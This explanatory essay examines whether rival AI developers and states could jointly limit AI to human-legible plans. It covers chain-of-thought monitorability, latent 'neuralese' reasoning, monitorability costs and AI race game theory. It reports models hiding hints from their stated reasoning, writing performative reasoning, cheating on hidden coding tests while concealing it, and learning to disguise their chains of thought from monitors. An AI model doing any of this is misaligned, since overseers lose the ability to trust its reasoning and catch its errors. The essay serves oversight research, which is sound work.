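# Could rival AI developers and states agree to use only AI plans that people can understand?

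## What does it mean to limit AI to plans people can understand?

A legibility restriction is a rule that an AI system may act only on plans that meet a stated standard of legibility. A plan here includes both the steps an AI proposes and the reasoning that led to them. It is legible to the degree that a qualified person, with tools if needed, can follow what it does and why. Some plans that work well may be plans nobody can follow, and a developer that gives them up may fall behind one that does not. So it matters whether competing companies and states could adopt the restriction together.

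Power grids illustrate what the rule would do. When a transmission line nears its limit, engineers can relieve it by switching equipment at substations so that power takes another route. According to *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025), a project summary from Britain's grid operator, NESO, experienced engineers do this work entirely manually. The work gets harder when they combine two or three switching actions, and software that handled such combinations could save about £75 million a year. One test grid has up to 2<sup>532</sup> possible configurations, roughly a 1 followed by 160 zeros, according to *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022).

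Suppose an AI searches that space and returns two plans for a congested evening. Plan A moves two lines at one substation. An engineer can trace the flows, see which line the plan relieves and say what would happen if a generator failed. Plan B changes settings at nineteen substations and scores better in simulation. A legibility restriction forbids plan B because, although each switching step is readable, nobody in the control room can explain why the combination works or when it would stop working.

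Limiting AI to plans people can understand rules out plan B even if it really is better. The argument for accepting that loss is that a simulation leaves things out. Someone who understands plan A may notice what the simulation missed, but the engineers can judge plan B only by its score.

Under this limit, a developer can still look for an understandable plan that does the same job. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) tests this on a simulated grid with 14 substations. The researchers trained a neural network to control the grid, then trained a decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no tests) to imitate it. The tree has 100 end points, few enough for an engineer to inspect. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, against 37 for the network, though the network was only partly trained, so the comparison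 favors the tree. A "forest" of 100 trees performed as well as the single tree but contains 190,628 nodes. Each node is a simple test, but no one could follow them all together. The single tree is a readable replacement for the network, but it doesn't explain the network's decisions, because it relies mainly on which equipment connects to which busbar, while the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. Readability also doesn't guarantee safety, since in one trial the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit.

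### Planner, evaluator and executor

The restriction depends on someone being able to reject a plan before it is carried out. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes a way of organising AI work that allows this. Generative models propose several plans, separate critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan within a set budget and schedule, rather than a single opaque agent both planning and acting.

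A legibility restriction applies at the evaluator. The planner may search any plans, including ones like B, but the executor may act only on plans the evaluator has passed. Drexler already regards poorly explained plans as "good candidates for rejection"; the restriction makes rejecting them mandatory. It must also require that a person can follow the plan, because a plan that the executor can carry out, such as plan B's flawless list of instructions for switchgear, may still be one that people can't follow.

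Drexler stresses that these are roles and that large AI models could fill any or all of them, which leaves open whose understanding counts. An AI critic can help an engineer by summarising plan B or looking for its weak points. But if the engineer merely accepts the critic's verdict, the plan is legible only to a machine. Choosing among plans also gives a person limited control. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a person who picked one plan out of four billion would convey only 32 bits of preference, while a serious plan contains kilobytes of detail. An evaluator that sends plan B back with questions will therefore steer the planner far more than one that only accepts or rejects.

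Grid operators already use a version of this split. The Dutch operator TenneT has a tool called GridOptions, which forecasts congestion over the next 24 hours and suggests ways to prevent it. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that it shows evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a conventional tool would give a single recommendation. Operators make every decision and carry it out themselves. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users. The operators scored 90 out of 100 on a set of tasks, and the three asked about workload reported almost none. But the test included no case in which the AI offered a poor solution, so it doesn't show whether the operators would have caught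 one.

Other grid decisions happen too fast for people to approve each one. Swissgrid's *Control Room* page describes an AI tool that decides how much balancing power the Swiss grid needs and activates it automatically, while operators keep an overview. A legibility restriction would have to apply to the controller's decision rule, so that people could check it before switching the controller on, as an engineer could read the 100-leaf tree. Drexler concedes that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks, and recommends the split for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

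### Why people can read much of a model's planning today

Unlike the grid controller above, today's general-purpose reasoning models produce an explanation of sorts because of how they work.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which transform long lists of numbers. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can perform only so many calculations in sequence before it must produce a token. A reasoning model gets past that limit by writing out intermediate results, which become input for later steps. This text is called the model's chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares writing it to jotting down one's working on a hard maths problem.

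Most current models can carry out long reasoning only through the tokens they write. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model keeps its earlier internal numbers, but what one layer computes is available only to the layers above it. The token is all that returns to the bottom layer for another round of processing. If the model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, compared with an internal state of perhaps thousands of numbers.

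This does not guarantee that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models use words much as humans do because they are trained on human writing. They also distinguish tasks on which a model *must* write out its reasoning from those on which it only tends to. A monitor can rely more on the text for the first kind, the hard tasks, because the model cannot do them without writing out its reasoning.

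Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified this reasoning using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can run without passing through anything readable. They break the model into elementary operations and count the steps along the longest unbroken path. Adding *n* numbers counts as about log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps, because a circuit can add pairs simultaneously. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the depth is at most 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

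Other designs behave very differently. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width of the internal state, *T* the number of tokens and *C* the number of reasoning steps. The formulas give the rate of growth, assuming that people cannot read the internal states.

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
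| Recurrent blocks | Tokens, plus a state that moves along the text inside a layer | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought | The final internal state, fed back in place of a token | *L* × *C* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Black-box memory | Unreadable records that persist between queries | No bound |

Latent reasoning, which researchers also call neuralese, is reasoning that a model carries in its internal numbers instead of readable text. It worries people who rely on reading the text because it lets a model run much longer chains of calculations before anyone sees a word. A model that takes 10,000 latent steps before writing a word can run a chain 10,000 times as long as a model that writes a word after every step.

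The change need not be visible from outside. Wang and colleagues built a design that still writes ordinary text but also feeds the full internal state back with each token. They point out that total depth stays the same, since *T* tokens still pass through *L* layers. But tokens no longer interrupt the chain of computation as they do in a standard model, because a second, wordless channel runs alongside the text. Their small, billion-parameter models often wrote shorter reasoning as a result. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, single out scaled-up versions of this design as especially concerning. They also found that depth has grown only slowly across the standard open models of recent years.

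One intermediate design, recurrent depth, sends data through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. According to Hashim, *The Information* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used the technique in its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. If so, Astra is much closer to the first row of the table than to the third.

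Latent reasoning would also undermine the division of roles. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns about designs in which AI agents communicate with one another through internal states. If a planner passes its plan to an executor this way, the evaluator between them cannot read it.

### Readable text is only a proxy

Suppose plan B comes with two pages of clear reasoning. The engineers can follow every sentence, but they still do not know whether the reasoning describes how the AI produced the plan.

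There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers slipped a hint into a question. Models frequently used the hint to answer but left it out of their written reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined the internal workings of nine open models and found that they had often settled on an answer before stating it in the text. These models were fairly small, and the method detects when an answer forms but doesn't show everything that went into it. Still, some of what reads like deliberation is written after the decision. The review also notes that written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to succeed at the task. Even then, Korbak and colleagues caution, a model may write out the harmless part of its reasoning and omit the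 incriminating part.

The proxy may also weaken with time. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues (2026) report that better base models can do more without writing anything down, and that some kinds of training make models better able to control what their chain of thought contains. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more intelligent.

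A stated standard of legibility could require more than clear prose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing a reader's understanding by asking questions about the model's computation whose answers the testers already know. For the grid, that might mean asking an engineer to use plan B's explanation to predict what happens when a particular line fails, then running that case to check the prediction.

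The chain of thought matters more when people can check less of a plan without it. Engineers can confirm plan A with their own power-flow calculations, however the AI came up with it. If a plan's important effects are remote or hard to simulate, people have to rely more on the stated reasons, and a false reason does more damage. Another commenter on Drexler's essay argued that a written plan is never enough by itself, and that overseers must also examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception. A legibility restriction leaves room for this, since its standard allows for tools. A rule that required only readable text would be easier to write but would protect less.

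### One developer's rule or everyone's

A developer can adopt a legibility restriction unilaterally, but it could lose business because a rival can sell plan B to the same grid operator. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the equivalent difficulty with readable reasoning a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if developers kept their models monitorable, but each may stop for fear that the others will. A joint restriction removes that fear if each party believes the others are complying.

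Joint restrictions differ in whom they bind. An agreement between companies binds only those that sign, so a newcomer can ignore it. Domestic law also binds unwilling companies, and regulators and courts can enforce it, but it may not reach developers in other countries. A treaty binds states, which must then impose the rule on developers at home, and perhaps on their own military and intelligence agencies. IAPS links the choice among these to the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. If the tax is small, promises between companies may be enough, but if it is large, every signatory has a reason to cheat.

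Whether such a rule could last depends on whether rival companies and governments would agree to give up plans like B, and whether each could tell if another had started using them again. It also depends on whether legible AI would bring enough benefits through customers, courts and regulation to make up for what a developer loses by giving up those plans. If it did, a developer would have a reason to keep to legible plans whatever its rivals did.

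## How much performance would a developer give up?

A developer that uses only readable plans may need more computing power, because its models write out more of their work, or its models may get fewer answers right. The developer may also miss discoveries that only an unreadable plan would have led to. Researchers have measured the extra computing and the lost accuracy in a few experiments, but nobody has a good way to count the missed discoveries.

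Most of the measurements concern monitorability, which is a weaker requirement than a legibility restriction. A monitor, usually another AI model, only has to predict something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, such as whether it is cheating on a test. The engineer looking at plan B has to understand why the plan works. A developer would therefore probably give up less performance to keep a model monitorable than to meet a full legibility restriction.

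### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In some, a monitor must use the model's reasoning to work out why its behaviour changed after one thing in its surroundings was altered. In others, the problem has only a few valid routes to the answer, and the monitor must identify which one the model took. In the rest, the monitor must predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

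OpenAI scores the outcome with a number called g-mean<sup>2</sup>. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that this is the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor catches) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it clears). Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves in 900. A monitor that catches 80 of the cheating runs and clears 810 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right 90% of the time but score 0 × 1 = 0, and one that flags everything would also score 0.

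OpenAI trained a family of models to find out what a developer would give up for monitorability. The largest used about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the smallest. OpenAI then trained them all further on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the models' monitorability at equal ability, measured by science questions, competition maths and programming contests.

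OpenAI found that a developer planning to run a large model with little reasoning could instead run a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's results and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing per answer. With that much computing, the large model could also reason for longer and get slightly better results. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing and the small loss of ability that come with choosing the smaller model. A likely reason the smaller model is easier to monitor is that a larger model does more calculation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

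OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one fell far from the trend, so part of the result may be due to chance. The ability tests also resembled the training tasks. The comparison leaves out waiting time, which may matter more than the computing bill to a grid operator facing growing congestion. Since every model in the family reasons in written text, the experiment can't measure what a developer would lose by giving up latent reasoning.

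Questioning the model after it answers may take less compute. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the reasoning behind each reply. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned little the first time, though OpenAI calls the results preliminary. A developer would need extra compute only for the answers it chose to inspect. Other developers can now run many of the same tests on their own models because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for g-mean<sup>2</sup> in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

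### What shorter reasoning saves

Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten a model's reasoning, since every token costs money to produce. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of shortening reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to answer science questions with less text, penalising long responses only on questions where all the model's attempts were correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the average length of its reasoning fell from 71 sentences to 24.

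The researchers then had an AI judge rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 on two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). They are whether a person could follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Compression lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48. A developer that refused to compress would therefore score about 0.3 points higher on monitorability, but its model would produce almost three times as much reasoning text.

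Even a small difference in the score may be worth that much lost performance, because the score is an average and one missing step could be the one a monitor needed. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their method measures how readable a model's reasoning is by default, and does not replace testing models that are trying to evade the monitor.

Training a model to produce readable work can also make it less accurate. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a strong model to write maths solutions that a weaker model could check, in experiments called prover-verifier games. The strong model ended up less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax".

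### What latent reasoning might save

The experiments above all compare models that reason in text. The main evidence on what developers would give up by ruling out latent reasoning is an informal survey from the IAPS report. A miscellaneous sample of technical AI safety people estimated how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The median respondent's central guess was a tenfold gain, but answers varied hugely. One of the report's authors guessed that coordination would fail if the gain was more than about threefold.

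This evidence is weak. The respondents were a convenience sample, and they were guessing about future designs at an unknown date. The threefold limit is one person's hunch, and its author conceded that nobody can know the size of the tax until models without readable reasoning overtake those that have it. Still, the survey suggests people who know the field consider a very large tax plausible. With a tenfold tax, a rival could run ten copies of a system for what a compliant developer pays to run one.

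Better evidence would come from two models that differ only in how they reason, but OpenAI's Astra doesn't provide that comparison. Hashim explains that recurrent depth, the technique Astra reportedly uses, is commercially valuable because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, but gives no figure for the gain. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that includes logic puzzles, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. A new model differs from its predecessor in many ways, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from recurrence. And if Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, even a comparison that isolated recurrence would measure the effect of only a small step towards latent reasoning.

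### Why the cost may rise

Developers give up little performance today by keeping reasoning readable, because models need written reasoning for hard problems. That need shrinks as base models improve. The November 2026 study by Pachocki and colleagues links the change to perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The lower the perplexity, the more the model can do without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes also improve a model's ability to reason without written text.

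Lower perplexity is a standard goal of pretraining, so a developer can make its models harder to monitor as a side effect of ordinary improvements. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought, and asks every frontier developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

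Suppose today's model needs 40 written steps to plan a grid repair, and its successor needs only five. A developer under a legibility restriction might have to make the new model write out the other 35 steps, or keep using the old one. A rival without the restriction would only have to generate five steps. If this happens with each new generation, the gap between the two developers grows.

The extra text would also be worth less to a monitor, because the new model doesn't need those 35 steps to make the plan.

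But people will also give stronger models harder problems, and some of those will still be too long to solve without writing out the steps. The performance a developer gives up may therefore grow fastest on routine work, while the most ambitious plans, where a hidden mistake could do the most harm, stay readable for longer.

Models may also get better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to reshape their chains of thought to make them harder to monitor. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. OpenAI's 2025 study had found that two large reinforcement learning runs did little damage to monitorability. These findings are compatible, because a model can gain the ability to disguise its reasoning without using that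 ability in tests. If models start to use it, a developer could give up just as much performance to keep reasoning readable and get less protection in return.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers may be able to counter this trend. Anwar and colleagues added a stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The training method then compares each answer's likelihood after its own chain with its average likelihood across all the chains.

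Say there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8 / 0.35, or about 0.83. (For longer answers, the method divides the logarithm by the number of tokens.) If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain wouldn't help a monitor predict the answer.

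A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so the method also penalises the model when a given chain starts leading to different answers. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

The researchers tried this on the model whose reasoning they had compressed. The table shows results for the more heavily compressed version, under the looser of two limits on how much the model's answers could change.

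| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Savings in text kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic questions) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (competition maths) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved. On GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning grew from 24 sentences to about 35, still half its original length. So a developer could keep most of the savings from compression and recover much of the monitorability. The new method may not explain all of this improvement, however, because simply rewarding the model for writing more did about as well in this experiment.

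It made a much bigger difference to a small coding model that had learned to cheat and hide it. This model often wrote programs that passed the tests it could see and failed the ones it couldn't. The changes were large:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Runs with a correct program | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
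| False alarms on other runs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Average length of reasoning, in tokens | 53 | 237 |

These rates imply that g-mean<sup>2</sup> rose from about 0.01 to 0.36. Extra length doesn't explain the rise, since the researchers also rewarded a model only for writing more, and the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheats even though it reached a similar length. The better model did use more than four times as much text. The researchers also deliberately started from a bad model, so the gain in accuracy doesn't mean that the developer of a good model would gain accuracy without giving something up.

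The same experiment shows how a developer could give up too much performance for monitorability. When the researchers removed the limit on changes to the model's answers, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats and g-mean<sup>2</sup> rose to about 0.44. But the false alarm rate rose to 20.1%, and the model wrote a correct program in only 20.7% of runs. A rule that set only a minimum monitorability score could push developers towards the less useful model.

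For models that had not been deliberately degraded first, the effect on reasoning length varied with the task. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model goes along with harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while the reasoning became about 10% shorter. On GPQA-Diamond, the looser limit made GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning 62% longer, but the share of reasoning chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, which is within the margin of error.

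So training can reduce the performance loss, and sometimes remove it. But Anwar and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how well the gains persist under further training and deliberate attempts at evasion, particularly as models get better at working without a chain of thought.

### Discoveries that nobody can follow

None of these experiments measures how much performance a developer would lose by giving up a plan that works better than anything people understand. Science questions and competition problems have known answers, and for some of OpenAI's evaluations, human experts listed the valid routes to a solution in advance. Such tests can show how much readability reduces performance on problems that people already know how to solve, but a plan like B would be valuable because nobody had thought of it.

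On the simulated grid with 14 substations, Dmitruka and Freivalds' readable tree performed as well as a forest too large for anyone to follow, so a developer using the tree seemed to give up no performance. That may not hold for a grid with 2<sup>532</sup> possible configurations. To measure the loss there, someone would have to find the best readable plan and the best unreadable one, and with so many possibilities they could never be sure they had found either.

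Some of the loss would be temporary. Engineers could still study plan B while a legibility restriction kept the AI from acting on it. If they work out after six months why the nineteen changes help, they can use the plan, and the developer has lost six months of its benefits. If they never work it out, the whole benefit goes to any rival willing to run the plan without understanding it.

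## When does a developer gain by breaking the rule?

A developer that gives up performance loses most when its rivals keep theirs, because they can then take its customers. But a developer that breaks a joint rule risks causing a disaster with its unreadable plans, and it would suffer from that disaster along with everyone else. An example with two developers and made-up numbers shows when the gain outweighs the risk.

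Each developer chooses either legible AI or opaque AI, which acts on plans like B that nobody can follow. They compete for a prize of 100, such as the profits from AI over the next few years, and get 50 each if they make the same choice. If only one chooses opaque AI, its AI's better performance lets it take an amount *g* from the other's half. *g* can range from 0, where opacity wins no extra business, to 50, where the opaque developer takes the whole prize. If there is a disaster, each developer loses 200, whoever caused it. The probability of a disaster is 5% if both choose legible AI, 20% if one chooses opaque AI and 25% if both do.

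A developer's payoff is its share of the prize minus its expected loss from a disaster. If both developers are legible, each gets 50 − 0.05 × 200 = 40. If one is opaque, each expects to lose 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the opaque developer gets 10 + *g* and the legible one gets 10 − *g*. If both are opaque, each expects to lose 50, which equals its half of the prize, so each gets 0.

| A developer's payoff | Rival is legible | Rival is opaque |
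|---|---|---|
| Developer is legible | 40 | 10 − *g* |
| Developer is opaque | 10 + *g* | 0 |

If *g* is below 10, a developer does better with legible AI whatever its rival does, so the developers don't need an agreement. At *g* = 5, for example, a developer with legible AI gets 40 instead of 15 if its rival's AI is also legible, and 5 instead of 0 if its rival's AI is opaque.

When *g* is between 10 and 30, each developer complies if it expects the other to. At *g* = 20, a developer facing a legible rival gets 40 by complying and 30 by defecting, while one facing an opaque rival gets −10 by complying and 0 by defecting. If a developer thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*, it therefore does at least as well by complying when *p* is at least (*g* − 10) / 20. This threshold is 50% at *g* = 20 and 90% at *g* = 28.

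When *g* is above 30, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by breaking the rule but both end up worse off than if they had kept it. When *g* is 40, a developer whose rival uses legible AI gets 50 with opaque AI and 40 with legible AI. If the rival uses opaque AI, the developer gets 0 with opaque AI and −30 with legible AI. Both therefore choose opaque AI, and each gets 0 instead of the 40 they would get if both used legible AI.

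We can't tell from public statements which range real developers are in. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts a January 2026 exchange in which someone asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He replied, "I think so", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. Their answers fit the middle range, but developers above 30 would also prefer that everyone complied, even though they would cheat once the others had stopped. Writers also disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe it as one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while a 2026 essay is titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

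Two developers in the same market may also be in different ranges. The limits of 30 and 10 are the extra disaster risk (15 percentage points for the first developer to go opaque and 5 for the second) multiplied by the loss of 200. A developer that expects to lose only 100 in a disaster has limits of 15 and 5. At *g* = 20 it would defect, even though a rival that expects to lose 200 would have kept the agreement.

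The middle range exists because the first opaque developer adds most of the danger, so the second has little reason to hold back. If the first added only 5 points and the second added 15, then between 10 and 30 each developer would want to do the opposite of its rival. One would go opaque, and the other would stay legible to avoid adding the further 15 points.

### Adding a penalty

Suppose the developers agree to penalize a defector by *F* if it is caught, which happens with probability *d*. Defecting against a legible rival now has an expected payoff of 10 + *g* − *dF*, so a developer gains by defecting unless *dF* is at least *g* − 30. For *g* = 40 and *F* = 50, *d* must be at least 0.2 to remove that gain.

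That is enough to sustain compliance but may not be enough to start it. If a developer expects its rival to defect, it gets −30 by complying and −*dF* by defecting too. It complies only if *dF* is at least 30, which requires a detection rate *d* of at least 0.6. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which each developer complies only if it expects the other to comply.

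Customers could also impose the penalty. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which developers that ignore safety precautions may be exposed. If they are, nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing that round. In the two-developer example, a defector with *g* = 40 would lose its entire share of the prize, 90, if caught, so a detection rate of about 0.11 would be enough to sustain compliance. This works only if buyers care about legibility and learn of violations in time.

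A developer above 30 can gain from a penalty that applies to both itself and its rival, because it may get 40 instead of 0. This may be one reason staff at competing companies would ask a government for help. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind had signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, if that becomes necessary.

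### More developers and better information

Most formal models of AI races are about how quickly or carefully developers build AI, not whether people can understand its plans. They apply to a rule requiring understandable plans only if breaking it gives one developer an edge while putting everyone in more danger, as in the example.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that several later ones build on. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

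If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher *µ* means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

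The formulas for all three cases in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is harmful here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving enmity lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. More competitors usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut safety in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

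In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add chance. Two states compete, and one with a lead of *k* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. They found that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless *m* is high. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that learn they are close. They cite the atomic bomb as an example. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

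The same formula shows why a large loss of performance can produce a small *g*. If we treat the chance of winning as an expected share of the prize, and opaque AI gives a lead of *k* = 1, then at *m* = 0.25 the opaque developer expects 56% of the prize. That makes *g* 6, and legible AI is still the better choice. At *m* = 1, *g* is 23, and at *m* = 2 it is 38, which is enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. A grid operator that buys whatever is cheap, safe and good enough keeps *m* low, but a race to automate AI research might make it very high.

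In both models developers choose how safe to be only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a rival later. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* allows responses. Two firms keep developing until they decide to stop for good, and once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop only if the other does too. Racing forever can sustain itself if a firm takes too long to find out that its rival has stopped, or if the firms don't trust each other to act rationally. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Faster detection can then do harm at first, because a firm may prefer to wait until it has seen its rival stop.

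In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume development. The risk depends on how far the leading firm has moved ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. The results fall into much the same three ranges as in the simple example. When the danger is low compared with the profits, the firms can only race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

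Whether information about rivals helps depends on what developers can do with it. A developer may take more risks if it learns that a rival is close behind, but if it learns quickly that a rival has started using opaque AI, it can respond before it falls far behind. Inspectors for a legibility restriction should therefore report whether each developer is complying and reveal as little as possible about how capable its models are.

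Having more developers also makes it harder to trust that all of them will comply. Suppose a developer faces four rivals, each 90% likely to comply independently of the others, and one opaque rival is enough to cause the losses in the example. The chance that all four comply is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. At *g* = 25 a developer needs to be 75% confident that all its rivals will comply, so it would defect even though it is 90% confident in each one.

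Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives another reason why the number of labs matters. When several labs share a risk, each considers only its own share of the harm that its speed adds, but keeps the whole advantage of getting ahead. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. Under a rule that maximised their joint payoff, this would take 69 months. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe with racing, compared with 4.1% under the rule. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

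In Gan's model, an agreement can also fail if it leaves developers free to compete in the dangerous way. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties or limit on speed. Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race. Even if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed level, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. A legibility agreement that required audits but still allowed plans like B would have a similar weakness, because a developer could pass every audit and still gain *g*.

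### Laggards and safety breakthroughs

The two developers in the example start out equal, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states with different levels of knowledge. Each chooses whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is smaller, the state that is behind will cut corners for a chance to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

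A behavioural experiment also supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took into account their opponent's choice in the previous round, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The participants were playing a simplified game, not running companies or governments, so the experiment doesn't show how often real developers would do this. But it suggests that a developer in second or third place is the most likely to break a rule requiring understandable plans, because it has the most to gain from a plan that the rule stops its rivals from using.

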